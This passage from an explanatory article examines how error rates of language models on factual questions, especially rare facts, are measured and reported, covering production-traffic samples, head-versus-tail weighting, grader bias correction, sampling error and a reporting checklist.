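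Some tests are based on what people ask about. The questions in FACTS Parametric, part of *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), cover topics that many users had shown interest in, and Wikipedia contains all the answers. But the test's developers kept only the questions that were still hard for models, so its error rates don't apply to users' questions in general.

### Samples of real conversations

Chatbot developers can estimate the error rate in everyday use from their users' conversations. OpenAI's 2025 chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* gives such estimates for models that could search the web.

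| Model | Wrong claims | Responses with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5 without thinking | 9.6% | 11.6% |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% |

GPT-5 with thinking made about 7.5 claims per response. If 4.5% of them were wrong and the errors were independent, about 29% of responses would contain at least one error. The chart's 4.8% is much lower because it counts only major errors, and probably also because errors cluster in a few responses.

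For the *GPT-5.2* system card, the safety report released with the model in December 2025, OpenAI again used prompts representative of real conversations. A grading model with web access looked for errors, and OpenAI concluded that GPT-5.2 with thinking was on par with its predecessors or slightly better. OpenAI's launch announcement, *Introducing GPT-5.2*, claims a larger improvement over GPT-5.1, with 30% fewer responses containing errors when the models had search and maximum reasoning effort. A blog post, *GPT‑5.2* (2025), cites a Mashable report that OpenAI's documentation gave average hallucination rates of 10.9% for GPT-5.2, 12.7% for GPT-5.1 and 16.8% for GPT-5, all with thinking. The drop from 12.7% to 10.9% is a reduction of only 14%. The 16.8% rate is more than three times either figure for GPT-5 with thinking in the earlier chart, so the sample, the grader or access to search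 must have made a large difference.

Two OpenAI system cards from 2026 report factual errors on conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged a factual error. The *GPT-5.5* system card, from April, warns that these conversations are "not a representative slice of all production traffic", and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* says that the true error rates in ordinary use should be much lower. Like SimpleQA, these samples consist of cases that earlier models got wrong. They can show whether a new model improves on an old one, as Astra did on GPT-5.6 Sol, but not how often the new model is wrong in ordinary use.

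Comparing a new model's answers with the flagged ones favors the new model, because users flagged the older models' mistakes, some of which they made by chance. A new model that was wrong equally often, but about different things, would look better. Rerunning the old model on the same conversations removes some of this bias, but not the part that comes from lasting gaps in the old model's knowledge.

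Flagged conversations probably also underrepresent errors about rare facts, because users can only flag mistakes they notice, and hardly anyone would notice a wrong birthday for a retired shopkeeper.

GPT-5.5's improvement over GPT-5.4 depends heavily on whether errors are counted per claim or per response. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5's claims were "23% more likely to be factually correct" than GPT-5.4's, but that its responses contained an error only 3% less often, because each response contained more claims. The 23% figure can't be literally true if more than 81% of GPT-5.4's claims were already correct, because accuracy would then exceed 100%. It may mean that the share of claims that were wrong fell by 23%.

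The GPT-5.5 card reports one result on representative prompts, in a test of deceptive behaviour that includes invented facts. OpenAI's general method, described in the card's section on prohibited content, is to take recent conversations with personal details removed, have the new model rewrite the last reply, and label the result automatically. GPT-5.5 seemed to invent facts more often than GPT-5.4, but OpenAI suspects that removing personal details caused false alarms and may have affected the two models differently. OpenAI also found that GPT-5.4's rates changed when it rewrote its replies this way, although the model and the kind of conversation were the same. Removing personal details may distort the rates for rare knowledge most, since the names of little-known people are among the details most likely to be removed.

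### Weighting common and rare questions

None of these estimates has a separate figure for rare facts. Suppose a model is wrong on 2% of head questions and 40% of tail questions. If w is the share of tail questions, the overall error rate is

(1 − w) × 2% + w × 40%

| Share of tail questions | Errors from the head | Errors from the tail | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.9% | 2.0% | 3.9% |
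| 50% | 1.0% | 20.0% | 21.0% |

For the same model and the same answers, a developer who samples ordinary conversations could correctly report an error rate of 3.9%, and a researcher who uses equal numbers of common and tail questions could correctly report 21%. Tail questions make up only one in twenty questions in the developer's sample but account for half of the errors.

The average can also hide where a new model has improved. The developer's figure would fall to 2.9% if the tail error rate fell from 40% to 20%, and to 2.95% if the head error rate fell from 2% to 1% instead. The overall rate would not show which of these improvements had occurred, though only the first would help someone researching an obscure painter. In the balanced sample, the figures would be 11% and 20.5%, respectively.

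The overall rate can fall without any improvement in the model. If obscure questions dropped from 5% to 3% of the total, the developer's figure would go from 3.9% to 3.1%. The real share is hard to determine, and 5% could be too low. Zhao and colleagues found that more than half of the names they kept from real conversations had no Wikipedia page.

### Instructions, format, effort and search

Changing the prompt can affect an error rate more than switching to a better model. Kalai and colleagues raised GPT-5-mini's error rate from 21% to 77% by telling it never to abstain. Models also differ in how readily they abstain by default. When Haas and colleagues ran models at their standard settings on SimpleQA Verified, GPT-5 attempted 95% of the questions and Claude Opus 4 attempted 36%. GPT-5 answered 44% of all questions incorrectly, compared with 16% for Claude Opus 4. But each was wrong on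 about 46% of the questions it attempted, so most of the difference came from how often they answered.

The form of the answer also affects the reported rate. Wei and colleagues left open whether a model that does well on short questions also gets facts right in long answers. Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) tested this in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* by asking models for the same facts alone and as part of a longer request. A model might correctly answer "When was Einstein born?" but give a different date when writing about his life. Across 16 models and 600 queries, the short and long answers disagreed systematically. Accuracy also depended on where in the answer a fact came, and runs of correct or incorrect answers tended to continue. Min and colleagues had earlier found more errors near the end of biographies, but facts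 near the end are often rarer. Rarity can't explain the gap between short and long answers, because both were tested on the same facts. So a tester can't use error rates from short questions to predict how many mistakes a biography will contain.

Reasoning effort seems to have a modest effect on the strongest models. On AA-Omniscience, Claude Fable 5.1 had an accuracy of 68% at its Max setting and 67% at Xhigh, but Artificial Analysis gives no error rates for either. The rankings allow a rough comparison of error rates for Claude Opus 5.5. At Xhigh, it came third on accuracy with 66% but was not in the top three on net score, so its net score was at most 46 and its overall error rate at least 20%. At Max, its net score was 48 and its accuracy at most 66%, so its overall error rate was at most 18%.

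If both rankings include both settings, Opus 5.5 was therefore wrong on at least one more question in every hundred at Xhigh than at Max, even allowing for rounding. The gap in its non-correct error rate is larger. On the rounded figures, that rate was at least 59% at Xhigh and at most 53% at Max. A difference this large could change the order of closely matched models.

In other comparisons, reasoning effort can have more effect on how large an improvement appears. OpenAI found that Astra's advantage over GPT-5.6 Sol on flagged conversations was especially large at very low reasoning settings. Reasoning helped models recall facts in Calderon and colleagues' tests, but it doesn't help as much with every task. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes experiments, not about rare facts, in which reasoning barely helped models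 judge whether claims were true. It raised their scores by an average of 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, and some scores fell.

Web search can have a much larger effect than any of these. Haas and colleagues report that models with tools get nearly perfect scores on SimpleQA Verified, although no model got more than 55% of the questions right from memory. Each question was written from web pages that state the answer, so a model only has to find one of them. Search helps less when the answer is harder to find or the source is harder to read. It reduced errors on HalluHard, but they remained common, and the Stanford researchers found that it helped inconsistently with fact-checking. Good results on questions with easily found sources may therefore not carry over to a question whose answer is in an obituary that isn't online.

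### Errors by the grader

Most large tests use a language model to grade the answers, and the grader makes mistakes. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that these mistakes bias the result in a predictable direction. The paper corrects for this with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect screening test.

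Applied to error rates, the formula needs two properties of the grader. Sensitivity is the share of wrong answers that it marks as wrong, and specificity is the share of all other answers that it correctly leaves unmarked. (Lee and colleagues estimate accuracy instead, so they define the two terms the other way round.) The grader catches some of the real errors and adds some false ones:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

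Solving this for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the grader has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95. An observed error rate of 10% then corrects to 0.05 / 0.85, or about 6%, and an observed rate of 60% corrects to 0.55 / 0.85, or about 65%. The first rate falls because the grader marks some correct answers as wrong. If 60 of 1,000 answers are wrong, it catches 54 of them but also marks 47 of the 940 correct answers as wrong, so almost half of the 101 errors it reports aren't real. The second rate rises because, when most answers are wrong, the grader misses more errors than it wrongly reports.

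With this grader, the observed rate is too high when the true rate is below a third and too low when it is above a third. A test with few errors on well-known subjects and many on obscure ones would therefore understate the difference between the two error rates. In this example, the observed gap is 50 percentage points and the true gap is 59.

That assumes the grader is equally good at grading both kinds of question. Suppose a model is wrong on 10% of questions in both groups and the grader's sensitivity is 0.90 for both, but its specificity is 0.98 for the head and 0.90 for the tail. The observed rates will be 10.8% for the head and 18% for the tail, a gap caused entirely by the grader.

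There is little direct evidence on whether graders do worse on rare facts. That probably depends on the grader's task. The SimpleQA grader only compares a short answer with a reference answer, which requires no knowledge of the subject. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded answers and disagreed with two grades. In their separate check with the third annotator, the grader wrongly rejected 15 of about 959 correct answers, or 1.6%. Those answers came from a person, though, and chatbots tend to write longer, vaguer ones.

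To find answers that confuse a grader, Haas and colleagues had it grade each answer ten times and then examined those whose grades varied most. One question asked for the full name of Juan Guzmán, a Colombian footballer born in 1988. The model replied that it could find no such player and that his name might be slightly different, which a grader could treat as either a false statement or an abstention. Models are more likely to give such replies about obscure people, so graders may well be less consistent on questions about rare knowledge, even with a reference answer.

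The original grader also marked a model wrong for saying that Edinburgh Castle had 2,111,532 visitors in 2018, because the reference answer was 2,111,578. Haas and colleagues now give an acceptable range for numerical answers. They also tell the grader to treat a reply as an abstention if it lists several candidates without settling on one, so that a model can't gain by naming every possibility.

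A grader without a reference answer has to recall the fact or look it up, so rarity should matter much more. In the Stanford experiments, models that judged claims from memory scored only about 0.1 to 0.3 out of 1. A grader that searches the web will do better but may count true claims about obscure subjects as unsupported, as happened in the tests of long answers.

To use the correction, a tester has people grade a sample of the same answers and compares their grades with the model's, which adds uncertainty. Suppose the sensitivity of 0.90 comes from 100 answers that people judged wrong, the specificity of 0.95 comes from 100 that they judged right, and the test has 500 questions. The main variance formula in Lee and colleagues then gives the corrected rate of 65% a margin of error of about 7 points, compared with 4 points if one ignores the grader's mistakes. The corrected rate of 6% also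 has a margin of about 6 points, so the true rate could be close to zero.

For the low rate, nearly all the added uncertainty comes from the estimate of specificity, because most answers are right. For the high rate, it comes mainly from the estimate of sensitivity. Lee and colleagues suggest first grading about ten right answers and ten wrong ones, and using the results to decide how many more of each to check. A test of rare facts would usually require checking more wrong answers, and a test of common facts more right ones.

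The correction works even if the human-graded sample has a different share of errors from the test, but only if the grader's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both. A tester therefore can't assume that figures measured on famous subjects apply to obscure ones. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives a similar warning about using one set of human grades to correct several models' results, and recommends measuring sensitivity and specificity for each model, with confidence intervals. It also cautions that when two models are nearly tied, a small bias left after the correction can put the wrong one ahead. The simple formula handles two categories, so a test that separates wrong answers, correct answers and abstentions needs an extended version to correct more than one rate at a time.

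### Sampling error and repeated runs

Even with a perfect grader, a test with few questions gives an imprecise error rate. If a model gets half of 100 questions wrong, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or about 10 points, so the true rate could be from 40% to 60%. Halving the margin takes four times as many questions. SimpleQA Verified has 1,000 questions, so its margin is about 3 points, and the 0.4-point difference between the scores of GPT-5 and o3 is far too small to rank them.

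This formula fails when there are no errors, because it gives a margin of zero. If a model's true error rate were 1%, it would have a 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%, chance of getting 300 questions in a row right. A model that makes no errors on 300 questions could therefore still have a true error rate of about 1%. In general, when there are no errors, the 95% upper limit on the true error rate is about 3 divided by the number of questions.

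Samples of ordinary conversations are inefficient for studying rare facts. If 5% of questions are about rare facts, a sample of 1,000 contains only 50 of them, and an error rate of 40% on those 50 has a margin of about 14 points. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take a sample of about 7,400 questions. It is more efficient to draw 500 questions from each group and then weight the results by how often people ask each kind. In the earlier example, this would give an error rate of 40% on rare facts, with a margin of 4 points, and an overall rate of 3.9%, with a margin of just over 1 point.

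A tester who publishes some of the questions for others to inspect should check that those questions are representative of the rest. When Artificial Analysis launched the new version of AA-Omniscience, the net scores of 86 models were on average only 0.2 points lower on the public questions than on the private ones. If later models score much higher on the public questions than on the private ones, they may have seen the answers in training.

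A model can also answer the same question differently on different runs. Suppose it always gets 40 of 100 questions right, always gets 40 wrong, and has an even chance on each of the other 20. Its average error rate is 50%, but single runs will mostly fall between 46% and 54%. Repeating the test and averaging the results reduces this variation, but not the 10-point margin of error from having only 100 questions, since another 100 might have been easier or harder.

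*Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, a 2026 report by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, shows such changes in everyday chatbots. Full Fact's staff asked several chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and graded the answers to 22 of them by hand. Many answers were accurate, but in a handful of cases a chatbot clearly contradicted its earlier answers, and one abandoned a coherent answer. The questions ranged from simple facts to public issues such as voter identification and support for asylum seekers. Because these are not tail questions and some answers changed with government policy, the report can't show how much answers about rare facts vary. Answers might vary more when a model is guessing a shopkeeper's birthday, as DeepSeek-V3's did for Adam Kalai's birthday.

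Asking each chatbot the same 22 questions daily for ten weeks would produce 1,540 answers per chatbot, but the sample would still contain only 22 questions. If a chatbot answered each question the same way every day, an error rate of 50% would have a margin of error of about 21 percentage points, however long the experiment ran.

How a tester accesses the model can also affect the results. After a separate Full Fact analysis of misinformation about news events, Google objected that the charity had used outdated Gemini models through a channel meant for developers. Google said it had tried the same claims on Gemini's website, where the chatbot consistently debunked them. Full Fact points out that outsiders can't tell which version of a chatbot people are using in an app.

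Published figures may change for other reasons. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that OpenAI changed some results in its launch announcement for Astra, mostly in the model's favour as far as Fortune could tell. A spokesperson said that "most evaluations have noise within a few percentage points". OpenAI also corrected Astra's results on a health test in its system card nearly three weeks after publication, because it had set up the test incorrectly. Neither change involved a test of rare facts, but both show why a figure needs a date and a version.

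### What a report on rare facts should state

To let readers interpret an error rate on rare facts, a tester should state:

- the rarity measure, the boundaries of each group, and the number of questions and subjects in it
- how the questions were selected, and which models' answers influenced the selection
- the model's version, the date, the means of access, the reasoning setting and whether search was on
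- the full prompt, including anything it says about abstaining
- the number of correct, partially correct and wrong answers and abstentions in each group
- the grader, its sensitivity and specificity in each group, and whether the rates are corrected
- the margin of error, and whether it covers the choice of questions, repeated runs and the grader's mistakes
- the weights behind any overall rate
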